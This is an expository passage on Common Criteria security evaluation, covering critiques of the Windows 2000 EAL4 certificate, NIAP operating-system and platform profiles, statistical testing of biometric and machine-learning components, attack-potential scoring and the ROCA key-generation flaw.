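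Jonathan Shapiro, who was developing a secure operating system at Johns Hopkins University, made two objections in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. The first was to the profile. CAPP was written for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to break in, and it excluded determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. Shapiro translated this as advice not to connect the computer to the internet, run email, or install software without complete trust in its developer. He considered even a word processor doubtful, because Microsoft had several times accidentally shipped CDs with viruses on them.

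The translation goes somewhat further than the profile's wording, but it identifies the weak point, which is that cooperative users can run hostile programs. An employee who opens an infected attachment starts a program that has all the employee's permissions. Windows 2000 should still keep that program out of other people's files, unless it exploits a flaw in the kernel. An evaluation that considered only casual attackers provides little evidence about such flaws.

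Shapiro's second objection was that EAL4 consists mostly of paperwork. He compared it to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the documents are there but never checks the numbers. He exaggerated in claiming that evaluators did not have to examine the software at all, since EAL4 required them to examine a sample of the source code and look for vulnerabilities themselves. But Windows 2000 had tens of millions of lines of code, and examining a sample falls far short of the complete analysis that Anderson had in mind.

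The main defence of the certificate is that the profile was public and stated its limits openly, so any buyer could have read the passage Shapiro quoted. When a reader pointed out that the profile also described itself as suitable for "a moderate level of risk", Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called the word "moderate" very unfortunate. He blamed a kind of "grade inflation" among Common Criteria specialists, who feared that people would see assurance as impossibly difficult.

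Jarvis (2004) replied in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that people often overstate what an EAL promises about a product's security. Jarvis added that profiles are optional and take independent groups a lot of time and effort to write. Shapiro had already conceded that CAPP was the most complete operating system profile then available, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better.

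The defence shows that nobody hid anything, but it is much less help to a buyer who heard only "EAL4" and then connected the computer to the internet. Jarvis's point that profiles are optional also counts partly against Microsoft, which could have claimed protection against stronger attackers in its own Security Target. Microsoft did add some requirements to CAPP's, and few vendors would volunteer for a harder test that their competitors could skip.

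Shapiro thought better systems were possible but would not run existing software, because the worst problems in Windows and Unix came from their design. That is a large part of why Anderson's third condition has been so hard to meet. According to the textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*, companies that sell platforms compete on features and have little reason to invest in careful implementation. Military buyers can demand mathematical proof at the highest evaluation levels, but in practice this limits those levels to small, simple products, such as encryption devices and smart card operating systems.

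### The current operating system profile

In August 2010 the US government published the Information Assurance Directorate's *US Government Protection Profile for General-Purpose Operating Systems in a Networked Environment*, which no longer treated operating systems as standalone. NIAP, the US evaluation scheme, now maintains the profile for these products and has been moving it to version 5.0.

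Some of the evaluators' instructions still read "TBD" in one text of that version, NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2025). A later text, NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2026), has the same threats and assumptions, as does version 4.3 from 2022, which an online catalogue entry, sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3* (2022), lists as active.

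The target consists of the kernel and its drivers, shared libraries, and those bundled applications that provide essential security services. NIAP describes three uses (personal computers, servers and cloud systems) and calls them "intentionally very broad". It names four threats, none of which depends on what the computer is for:

| Threat | Example | Main protections required |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | An outsider sends a malformed message to a service | Encrypted connections, limits on log-in attempts, memory protections |
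| Eavesdropping | Someone reads traffic between two computers | Encrypted connections |
| Local attack | A hijacked application sends hostile requests to the kernel | File permissions, protected system files, memory protections, signed updates |
| Limited physical access | Someone has a few minutes alone with a laptop | Limits on log-in attempts, encrypted passwords and keys |

NIAP assumes that the hardware is trustworthy, the administrator is neither careless nor hostile, and the user is neither hostile nor wilfully negligent. The assumption about users resembles CAPP's, but NIAP adds that malicious software could act as the user, so requirements that confine such software still apply. On paper, this answers Shapiro's objection about honest users who run hostile programs.

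The 2025 text has 27 mandatory requirements. Ten come from the cryptography class, and only one is about keeping users out of each other's files. To test that requirement, the evaluator creates two accounts. The evaluator tries to read, change and delete the first user's file from the second account, then tries to create a file in the second user's home directory from the first account. All four attempts must fail. The evaluator then confirms that the first user can still change and delete the file.

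Other requirements make attacks on the system itself harder. Ordinary users must not be able to modify the kernel, the system's programs or the audit logs. The system must check the integrity of its own kernel at start-up and refuse updates whose digital signature is invalid. It must also place programs at unpredictable locations in memory, because many attacks depend on knowing these locations. NIAP requires at least eight bits of randomness, which gives at least 256 possible locations. To test this, the evaluator starts three of the system's programs on two identical machines and compares their memory locations. The three must include the web browser and mail client if the system has them.

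These tests show that the protections work against obvious attempts to violate them, but provide much less evidence about whether a program could bypass them. Evaluators work from the Security Target and the public guidance and do not examine the vendor's development process. They search public sources for known vulnerabilities and test whether the system resists an attacker with "basic" attack potential, the lowest rating. NIAP acknowledges in the profile that most vulnerabilities found in operating systems require more skill than that. It does not expect laboratories to test for those vulnerabilities until the laboratories have suitable shared tools.

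US evaluators now check more demanding requirements in less depth than in the Windows 2000 evaluation. sec-certs lists version 4.3 at EAL1. This approach makes the tests cheaper and easier to repeat. But a laboratory that never sees the source code cannot analyse the kernel, so the evaluation cannot establish Anderson's third condition, which calls for complete analysis.

### What the operating system profile leaves to the user

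Users decide which programs to run on an operating system, and NIAP covers those programs in separate profiles, such as the one for application software. An application bundled with the operating system cannot be evaluated as part of it if the application has its own more specific profile. NIAP also notes that privileged applications can effectively extend the operating system, but excludes them from the operating system's evaluation. If a customer installs antivirus software with a kernel driver, that driver runs with the same powers as the code the laboratory evaluated.

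Some systems let an administrator restrict which programs can run. NIAP includes this feature in the profile but does not require it, and notes that it stops only the direct execution of programs. It does not block interpreters, which are programs that carry out instructions from a file, such as the spreadsheet component that runs macros. An approved interpreter can perform any computation written for it, so even a short list of approved programs doesn't determine what the computer can do.

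The customer also has to use the protections. NIAP expects organisations to give people ordinary accounts with as few privileges as possible, and separate accounts for administrative work. *System Evaluation and Assurance* reports that the access controls in common operating systems often go unused, because developers find it much easier to make their code run with administrator privileges. The reference monitor then allows nearly everything. The profile requires encryption only for sensitive data such as passwords and keys, so an organisation that wants to protect documents on lost laptops needs products certified under other profiles.

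### The computing platform profile

Operating system evaluators assume that the hardware is trustworthy. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), version 2.0, gives buyers a way to check part of that assumption. It applies to servers, desktop computers, laptops and tablets, but not to phones, network equipment or printers, which have their own profiles. The evaluation covers the hardware and its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine and controls its components. NIAP calls everything that runs on top, including the operating system, "tenant software" and excludes it. This evaluation is therefore even further removed from the computer's eventual use than an evaluation of the operating system.

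NIAP lists nine threats. Three are ways into the platform, through a network connection to its own management system, a physical attack on the hardware, or tenant software that attacks the firmware. Someone might also gain administrator status without authorisation, change the configuration or supply a malicious firmware update. An attacker who succeeds might exploit a security function that has failed, or hide permanently in the firmware and survive a reinstallation of the operating system. The ninth threat is a side channel, through which a tenant learns secrets from physical effects of the machine's operation.

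Direct attacks by one tenant on another are out of scope. If a company runs two customers' software on one server, the operating system or virtualisation software has to keep them apart.

The eleven mandatory requirements concentrate on firmware. The platform must not run firmware that someone has modified outside the authorised update process. An administrator who logs in with a default password must change it immediately. The connections that manufacturers build in for testing and debugging must not expose or alter users' data or the firmware after delivery. The evaluator checks this by trying every documented command on these connections.

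Further requirements depend on where the machine will stand. A server in a guarded data centre needs audit records and administrator log-ins, and an unguarded server must also notify someone if an intruder opens it. An office desktop needs only audit records on top of the basic requirements. NIAP calls these situations "use cases", but it defines them by the surroundings and the expected attackers, without specifying what the computer will calculate.

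The nine assumptions show how much remains unexamined. Evaluators take it that:

- administrators are trustworthy and set the machine up correctly;
- the manufacturer supplies timely updates and administrators install them;
- the surroundings give the machine whatever physical protection its use case calls for;
- in some use cases, people with physical access are not trying to subvert it;
- the developers are not hostile, and nobody has tampered with the hardware before delivery;
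- the manufacturer's signing key is secure;
- the roots of trust are free of malicious capabilities.

A root of trust is a component that checks the others when the machine starts. NIAP says its integrity "cannot be verified", so the buyer has to trust it.

NIAP also matches these assumptions carelessly to the profile's objectives for the environment. It pairs both the assumption about the manufacturer's signing key and the one about the supply chain with the objective that the customer's administrator is trustworthy. An honest hospital administrator has no influence over how a manufacturer stores its keys, so the buyer would have to ask the manufacturer directly.

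### What the approach achieves and what it needs

A bank and a school can rely on the same operating system certificate because the evaluation result does not depend on the programs either one runs. The protections also apply to programs written after the evaluation. Smart cards that accept new programs rely on the same kind of separation. This is an achievement for a method that otherwise starts from a product's function, but it requires two things that a general-purpose system may lack.

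The first is a boundary that software or hardware can enforce. In an ordinary desktop system, the strongest boundaries separate user accounts from each other and programs from the kernel. The processor and the kernel enforce both, so evaluators can test them. Programs that the same person runs are much less separated from each other, and the operating system profile does not require a system to protect a user's files from that user's own programs.

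The second is a policy that someone can state without knowing how the platform will be used, such as a ban on reading other users' files without permission. Many policies that matter to users depend on the use. A backup program reads all of a person's documents and writes encrypted copies. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, does the same and then deletes the originals, as a tidy-up tool might after a backup. The reference monitor allows all of these operations because the user has permission for them, but they are an attack if the user didn't want them.

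Narrower boundaries limit what a hostile program can do. Phones, for example, give each application its own permissions, so a hostile game cannot normally read the owner's messages. But someone, often the phone's owner, still has to decide which permissions each application should have, and that depends on what the application is for. A laboratory can test whether the phone enforces the owner's decision, but not whether the decision was sensible. The same would be true of an AI agent running inside an enforced boundary.

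## Testing listed functions and testing learned behaviour

When an evaluator tests whether one user can delete another's file, the evaluator knows the correct result before the test starts. The operating system applies the same rule to every file, so one refusal is good evidence that it will refuse other attempts. When the evaluator tests a component that learned its behaviour from examples, such as face recognition, the evaluator still knows whether two photographs show the same person. But a correct answer about one pair of faces is weak evidence about another pair, and the developer expects some answers to be wrong.

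### From a blank to a test

Many functional requirements in the Common Criteria catalogue contain gaps that the developer fills by choosing from a fixed list (a "selection") or writing in a value (an "assignment"). Until someone fills the gaps, a requirement to encrypt network connections, for example, is too vague to test.

Suppose a router must encrypt its connections with TLS, the protocol that protects most websites. The Protection Profile lists cipher suites, which are named combinations of cryptographic methods, and the developer selects the twelve that the router supports. The evaluator then runs twelve tests. In each one, the evaluator's computer offers the router a single suite and records the network traffic to see whether the router accepts it. Other tests check that the router rejects what it should not accept, such as an outdated version of TLS.

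Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes what can go wrong at this stage. Patel, now an independent researcher, evaluated network and server products at a US-accredited laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and uses that experience and published documents to sort recurring failures into nine classes. Patel makes no claims about how often each failure occurs, and one person's work at one laboratory may not be typical.

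In one example, a Security Target lists twelve cipher suites but the device supports only nine. Patel thinks vendors rarely do this on purpose. They may copy claims from an earlier product's Security Target, or write them from a specification sheet instead of the product version they send to the laboratory. Sometimes the product has the function, but following the instructions for setting up the evaluated configuration switches it off. Testing one suite at a time catches all of these mistakes, because the evaluator only has to compare two lists.

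Other claims are harder to check. If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recorded traffic shows that the connection closed but not why. Some requirements concern failures that an outsider cannot cause, such as a fault in the hardware that generates random numbers. The vendor may then supply a modified version for testing, so the laboratory tests a slightly different product from the one customers receive.

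The tests also provide little evidence about combinations. If a product has ten settings that can each be on or off, an evaluator can try each setting both ways in 20 tests, but there are 1,024 combinations. Patel gives the example of a device that resumes an earlier connection after someone has revoked the other party's certificate. The evaluator may test resumption and revocation separately but never together.

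Even for ordinary software, completing a list of tests leaves some behaviour untested. Evaluators can partly make up for this by reasoning about the code. If the same few lines handle every file, they can learn something about the other files by testing one.

### Why a learned component has no list

The developer of a machine-learning component chooses a general structure and runs a training program instead of writing rules for each case. The program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the component's answers fit a collection of examples.

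*Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes the code of a learned component as generic, fairly simple and usually less prone to error than ordinary software. Failures come mainly from the weights, whose combined effect people usually cannot follow. A laboratory that reads the source code therefore learns little about which faces the component will confuse.

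Patel argues that the method used in Protection Profiles fails for learned components because its precision depends on lists. An evaluator can test each of twelve cipher suites, but a learned function has no such list to work through. Its version also changes whenever its weights do, which raises the question of whether each retraining counts as a change to the certified product. People discover its typical failures, such as errors on unfamiliar inputs or on inputs designed to fool it, rather than listing them in advance. Patel finds it unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier should specify, or what a standard test of a classifier would look like.

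This part of the study draws on public documents and the structure of the method, not on Patel's laboratory work. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 2^80,000 forms, which is too many to list. An ordinary program that opens image files faces just as many possible inputs, so the number alone does not make testing hopeless. The bigger difference between the ordinary program and a learned system is that the ordinary program has written rules, which let an evaluator treat millions of inputs as one case.

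Evaluators of fingerprint and face recognition already state requirements as a maximum error rate, so Patel's doubt about what a requirement could assert goes too far, at least for this kind of classifier.

### A requirement with an error rate in it

A biometric system enrols a user by recording a finger, face or other feature and storing a template of it. When someone later tries to unlock the device, the system scores how similar the new sample is to the template and accepts the person if the score is above a threshold.

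Two samples of the same finger are never identical, so a fingerprint system makes two kinds of mistake. The false accept rate is the proportion of attempts by the wrong person that succeed, and the false reject rate is the proportion of attempts by the right person that fail. A higher match threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, so evaluators have to measure both rates at the same threshold. Otherwise a developer could use a strict setting to show that the product is secure and a lenient one to show that it is convenient.

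The Biometrics Security international Technical Community (BIO-iTC), a group of government agencies, laboratories, vendors and academics, writes Common Criteria requirements for unlocking phones and similar devices this way. It published the first version in May 2020. A draft of the next version, BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), which extends the Protection Profile for mobile devices, contains these gaps for the developer to fill:

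| Gap in the requirement | What the module allows | What a developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Eye, face, fingerprint or vein | Fingerprint |
| False accept rate | 0.01% or less | 0.002% |
| False reject rate | 5% or less | 3% |
| Confidence level for each rate | 80% or more | 80% |

The requirement has the same form as one for a cipher suite, but the evaluator tests a claim about how often the component is wrong. BIO-iTC notes that another ISO standard suggests false accept rates of 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% for basic, medium and high assurance, so the module's maximum rate matches the medium level. The module covers only unlocking the device. BIO-iTC says that payments and online banking would need a separate profile with higher assurance, so even for this component the acceptable error rate depends on the use.

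### What a clean test can show

To test a claim like this, the laboratory must infer a rate from a limited number of trials. Suppose the component makes a mistake on a proportion p of uses, and the laboratory runs n independent tests that represent those uses. The probability that every test succeeds is (1 − p)^n. If every test does succeed, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of 3.

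If a component passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower that bound to one in a million, the laboratory would need three million tests without a failure.

Biometric laboratories can get many comparisons from a few volunteers. The thresholds in the BIO-iTC module resemble those in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules of an industry association's separate certification scheme for passwordless login. Each volunteer enrols and then unlocks the device several times. The laboratory stores the samples and compares each volunteer's samples with the other volunteers' templates. With 245 people there are 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs, and if none of them produces a false match, the 95% upper bound on the false match rate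 is 3/29,890, or about 0.01%.

The scheme has four levels for components built into login devices:

| Level | Volunteers | Highest false accept rate | Highest false reject rate | Highest acceptance rate for each type of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

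At the two levels with only 25 volunteers, the vendor must also supply its own test data to support a false accept rate of 0.01%. The laboratory checks that its smaller test is consistent with the vendor's claim.

The FIDO Alliance requires 80% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the formula with 1.61. The bound for 245 people falls to about 0.0054%, and 180 people would be enough for a bound of 0.01%. At 80% confidence, a product whose true rate is exactly at the limit has roughly a one in five chance of passing, compared with one in twenty at 95%. The alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail by bad luck.

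A product can also pass with some false accepts, in which case the laboratory uses bootstrapping. It draws 245 volunteers at random from its own list, allowing repeats, and calculates the false accept rate for that group. It does this at least 1,000 times and checks that 80% of the results are below the limit. In a simulation with 298,900 comparisons, a product could make up to 23 false accepts and still meet the 0.01% requirement.

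The rule of 3 assumes that the tests are independent, but the 29,890 pairs are not, because each volunteer appears in 244 of them. One person whose finger is unusually easy to match could cause many errors. The laboratory may also count up to four fingers from one person as separate volunteers, as long as it tests at least 123 people. Bootstrapping addresses this by redrawing whole volunteers, which shows how much the result depends on a few of them. But if the test produced no errors, every redrawn group has no errors either, and bootstrapping gives a rate of zero. In that case the FIDO Alliance goes back to the rule of 3, so the best results rely on the assumption of independence even though the pairs are not independent.

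The measured rate also needs adjusting for how people use the device. Enrolling two fingers roughly doubles a stranger's chance of a false match, and enrolling five at 0.002% each raises it to about 0.01%. If the device then allows five tries before it asks for a password, the stranger's chance rises to about one in 2,000.

Some devices also update the stored template after each successful match. The laboratory lets such a device finish adapting and then switches off updating for the test, but the customer's device continues to change after certification.

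### Fake fingers and faces

The false accept rate measures how often a system accepts strangers whose own finger or face matches by chance. The FIDO Alliance warns that the rate gives no information about dedicated attacks. Laboratories therefore test separately for presentation attacks, in which the attacker uses a fake finger or face.

The alliance sorts fakes by how much time, skill and equipment they need. The easiest, such as a printed photograph from social media held up to the camera, take less than a day and no special skill. Harder ones include gelatin fingerprints, paper masks and a video of the user blinking. For each product, the laboratory chooses six types from the easy group and eight from the harder group. It makes one fake of each type for each of 15 volunteers and tries each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type. At the 7% limit, a product can accept up to 10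 of the 150, and at the 15% limit it can accept up to 22. The laboratory does not have to test the most difficult fakes, such as silicone masks or 3D-printed fingers.

A 7% limit is 700 times as high as a 0.01% limit. If each attempt with a fake had a 7% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker with five tries would get in about 30% of the time. At 15%, they would get in about 56% of the time. These are the worst results the rules allow, and many products may do much better. But someone who reads only the false accept rate would greatly underestimate the risk from a thief with a good copy of the owner's fingerprint.

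The Common Criteria module uses the same limits of 15% and 7%, and BIO-iTC has published instructions for making and testing fake eyes, faces, fingerprints and veins. However, the BIO-iTC draft lets developers choose not to claim any detection of fakes. The product then only has to counter people who use their own finger or face, so a phone could receive a certificate even if a photograph unlocked it.

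The ISO/IEC 19989 series adapts Common Criteria evaluation to biometric systems. Part 1 is the framework, Part 2 covers recognition performance, and Part 3 covers the detection of fakes. The FIDO Alliance points out that the series leaves most injection attacks to ordinary security evaluation instead of covering them. In these attacks, an attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or computer-generated video straight to the software. For remote identity checks, where a company compares a customer's selfie with an identity document, the alliance requires vendors to document their protections against injection. The laboratory checks this documentation but does not have to attempt an attack.

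ISO has started a project, ISO/IEC 25456, on detecting injection attacks. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, in March 2025 that project was still at an early stage and a revision of Part 1 of ISO/IEC 19989 had reached its second working draft.

### When the tests do not resemble the use

The 3/n bound holds only if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs in use. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so they are not a random sample. Suppose a component fails on one input in a billion. A laboratory that runs 3,000 random tests will almost certainly see no failure, and its bound of 0.1% will be correct. But an attacker who finds one of the bad inputs can use it every time. Adversarial examples are inputs crafted to mislead a model.

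Ordinary software has a similar problem, since a single malformed message can crash a program that passed every functional test. Evaluators therefore search for vulnerabilities as well as checking functions. But a developer can often repair an ordinary program by correcting a few lines, which the evaluator can then read. ETSI notes that developers cannot easily repair a learned model in one place. They may have to rebuild it, and improving it in one respect can make it worse in another.

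The sample can also be unrepresentative even when there is no attacker. The FIDO Alliance sets targets for the volunteers' age, gender and skin tone, but it excludes anyone under 18 and recommends leaving out identical twins. The measured rate may therefore be a poor guide to whether a child can unlock a parent's phone, or whether one twin can unlock the other's.

ETSI recommends weighting each test by how often its situation occurs in use. For example, a laboratory might test software that detects people in camera images on 900 daytime pictures and 100 night pictures. If the software fails on 9 of the daytime pictures (1%) and 10 of the night pictures (10%), its overall failure rate is 1.9%. The weighted rate is 5.5% for a shop that uses the camera equally by day and by night, and 10% for a car park that uses it only at night, so the overall rate understates the failures both customers would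 see.

This correction is possible only if someone knows how the customer will use the component. ETSI calls an environment that nobody can fully specify, such as road traffic, an "open context". It concludes that without a complete description of the purpose and context, testing has no objective basis and nobody can say whether the test data are representative. Developers can only select examples by their best guess, and for a general-purpose system they have even less to base that guess on.

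Examining the place where a system will be used helps to some extent. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, recommend that an independent team compare the training and test data with data from that place. They also recommend that the team retrain and retest the model itself in a close copy of the real setting. This could have revealed the problem at the car park. But the team needs access to training data that developers often keep private, and Smith, Martinez and colleagues admit that changes in an environment are difficult to predict. The comparison is also much harder for a product that thousands of customers use in different places.

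### Which mistakes count as failures

A router fails the test if it accepts even one broken certificate that it is specified to reject. For a learned component, ETSI considers some errors unavoidable and says that a single counterexample may not show a fault. The tester should show that the failure is statistically relevant. ETSI concedes that nobody has yet adequately defined which deviations should count.

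That view makes sense for a component that sorts holiday photographs, but much less for one that protects something, since an attacker may need only one success. Biometric evaluators agree on numbers in advance, such as 10 accepted fakes in 150, and rely on the device to limit the number of tries. Both measures depend on the task being narrow. Every comparison has one correct answer, the laboratory can recruit people to provide the data, and the device can count failed attempts. An assistant that drafts letters or operates other software may have no single correct answer, and it may not be able to distinguish a failed attack from an ordinary request.

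ETSI also recommends testing the data, the training process, and the software that prepares the model's inputs and acts on its outputs, as well as the model itself. An isolated misclassification may have no effect, or it may cause the whole system to fail. The recommendation fits the Common Criteria fairly well, because evaluators already examine development records and the parts around a component. But ETSI's document is a survey of methods and does not set thresholds that a laboratory could use to pass or fail a product.

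### The ISO projects on AI

ISO says that ISO/IEC 26160, the project that grew out of the PWI 25240 study, will provide notes on applying existing assurance requirements and evaluators' individual checks to AI. It will also consider a new class of functional requirements specific to AI.

The notes could, for example, explain what a laboratory should ask for when the "design" of a component is mostly its weights and training data. They would adapt how evaluators gather evidence without specifying what a learned component must do. The new class of functional requirements could answer Patel's question directly, but ISO has committed only to considering it.

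The study led to a second project, ISO/IEC 25959, which covers how to score the effort needed to attack image recognition based on deep learning, for uses such as face recognition, self-driving cars and video surveillance. It was at the working draft stage in March 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3. ISO/IEC 26160 is also at an early stage. ISO lists it as a registered project for which a working group has prepared a draft.

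The work nearly overlapped with a proposal on trustworthy AI from another ISO committee. The two groups resolved this in March 2025, when ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 said that functional safety and legal compliance were outside its scope. A certificate based on the new document would therefore not establish that an AI system is safe or lawful.

The Common Criteria allow requirements from outside the standard catalogue, so developers need not wait for ISO to write one for a learned component. BIO-iTC used this option for biometrics. Under the US scheme's exact conformance rule, a single vendor cannot add such a requirement, so a technical community would have to write it first. The community would need to agree on an acceptable error rate and on a sample of uses for measuring it.

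## Searching for vulnerabilities and rating attacks

Functional tests cover the behaviour a developer listed, so a laboratory must also search for unlisted behaviour that an attacker could exploit. Because this search could go on indefinitely, the Common Criteria limit it by specifying in advance the attacker a product must resist. Evaluators look for weaknesses, estimate how much effort each attack would take, and fail the product only if that attacker could carry one out.

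### From public sources to a verdict

Evaluators follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which has five levels of vulnerability analysis:

| Level | Attacker the product must resist | How evaluators search |
|---|---|---|
| VAN.1 | Basic | Public sources |
| VAN.2 | Basic | Public sources and an informal look at the developer's documents |
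| VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | The same, concentrating on parts that raised concerns earlier |
| VAN.4 | Moderate | Public sources and a planned examination of all the design evidence |
| VAN.5 | High | The same as VAN.4 |

At VAN.1 and VAN.2, evaluators need to know only what someone could learn from security mailing lists and regular vulnerability bulletins. From VAN.3 upwards, they also search conference papers and university theses. Patel points out that they search by name. If nobody has told the laboratory that a device contains an outdated encryption library, the evaluators cannot look up the library's known flaws. A complete list of components solves this problem, and the developer has to supply one at VAN.4, for example.

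Evaluators then hypothesize how an attack might work. An attacker might bypass a protection, tamper with it, or attack it directly, for example by guessing passwords. They might also learn secrets by monitoring side effects, such as how much power a chip uses. The instructions can be a weakness too if they lead an honest administrator to set the product up insecurely. A needlessly complicated interface is only an "area of concern" until the evaluator knows a way to attack it, at which point it becomes a potential vulnerability.

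The evaluator then does penetration tests, writing down the equipment, starting conditions, input and expected result for each in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it. Evaluators can improvise further tests as they learn more. They don't have to complete every attack, but they must consider whether an attacker could. For instance, if an experiment reveals part of a secret key, they work out how hard it would be to get the rest.

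The product fails if the named attacker could carry out any of these attacks. The evaluators list harder attacks as residual vulnerabilities in their technical report, which, according to Patel, schemes do not publish. The evaluators can also dismiss a weakness as "infeasible" because of a protection in the operational environment, such as regular patrols, that the laboratory has assumed but not tested.

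### How evaluators score an attack

When it is unclear whether the named attacker could succeed, evaluators add up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the limit rises month by month from two to six, and 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
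| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

Time includes both finding the weakness and exploiting it. Restricted knowledge is information that the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and only a few people have critical knowledge. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples of it. Access is difficult if the attacker needs at least a month or at least 100 samples. Specialised equipment includes power analysis tools and hundreds of PCs linked over the internet.

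The total determines the rating of the attack and the levels that the product can still pass:

| Total | Rating | Levels the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.1 to VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.1 to VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All |

If evaluators find a successful attack worth 21 points, a product that claims VAN.5 fails, but the same product would pass at VAN.4 with the weakness still in it.

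The Common Criteria state that the point values are "not mathematically proven", and a national scheme can prescribe others for a particular technology. An attacker's motivation is not scored, although it is part of the definition of attack potential. Adding up the factors can also mislead, because one weakness may make another easier to exploit, so several attacks that each look difficult can be easy in combination.

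### Guessing a pass number

The Common Criteria illustrate the calculation with a system whose users log in with a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and users cannot choose runs such as 4567. Nobody controls access to the terminals. After six wrong guesses a terminal locks for an hour, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking the terminal.

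Evaluators assume the worst case, which is that the user chose only four digits:

- There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers without a repeated digit.
- Removing seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026.
- On average the attacker needs half of these, or 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

The attack takes between a day and a week, which scores 1. A layman can carry it out with standard equipment and public knowledge, so expertise, equipment and knowledge score 0, and easy access scores 1. The total of 2 makes it a Basic attack, so the product fails at every level. The Common Criteria give a total of 1 and describe the attack as "below" Basic, but their tables assign a point for easy access and have no rating below Basic. The product fails with either total.

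Suppose the developer now requires six digits. There are 151,190 possible numbers, and an average search at one terminal takes about 52 days, which scores 7 for time. If evaluators treat more than a month at a terminal as difficult access, they add 10. The total of 17 rates as Moderate, and the product passes at levels up to VAN.3. But if nobody watches the terminals, access is unlimited and scores 0, so the total is 7 and the product fails at every level.

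The lock also applies to the terminal, not the user's account, so an attacker who uses ten terminals at once would finish in just over five days. This reduces the time score from 7 to 1, so the result depends heavily on whether the evaluator thought of using ten terminals.

### ROCA

*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes a flaw in chips made by Infineon, which other companies build into identity cards, security tokens and computers. The chips generate keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can calculate the private key. Finding the primes is normally impractical, but Infineon's software library constructed primes with a recognisable structure, which made it much easier.

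An attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the chip. Breaking a 1,024-bit key took one processor core about 97 days and cost $40 to $80. A 2,048-bit key took one core about 141 years and cost $20,000 to $40,000, but an attacker could divide the work among thousands of processors. Nemec (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, and that an ordinary laptop could recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds.

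Some of the devices were certified at EAL5 with additional requirements, and the flaw had been present since at least 2012. According to *sec-certs*, the Estonian government learned of the problem in early September 2017, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the affected identity cards.

This is partly because vulnerability analysis under the Common Criteria excludes attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm. Evaluators instead check the algorithm's implementation through design review and functional tests. RSA itself was sound, and the flawed keys could encrypt and sign like any others, so ordinary functional tests were unlikely to reveal the problem.

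A laboratory could still have found the ROCA flaw. Nemec and colleagues found it by studying the statistical properties of a large number of keys collected from smart cards, without taking a chip apart or reading its code. In 2013, Bernstein and colleagues had already broken 184 keys from government-issued smart cards that the manufacturer advertised as certified. Those cards had a different flaw, in their random-number generators, but the case showed that key generation on certified cards needed closer examination. At least one product affected by ROCA received its certificate the following year, in 2014.

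Patel explains that evaluators can follow a process of searching, forming hypotheses and testing them, but no prescribed step guarantees that they will find an unknown flaw. This is a fair defence of the individual laboratories, but it is less reassuring to a buyer who took VAN.5 to mean that even highly capable attackers would fail.

The scoring adds a further difficulty, because the same flaw earns different scores at different times. Here is an illustrative calculation for an attack on a 1,024-bit key, using about 100 processor cores:

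| Factor | Before the discovery | After publication of the method | After someone shares a working program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over six months: 19 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
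| Total | 29, Beyond High | 14, Moderate | 4, Basic |

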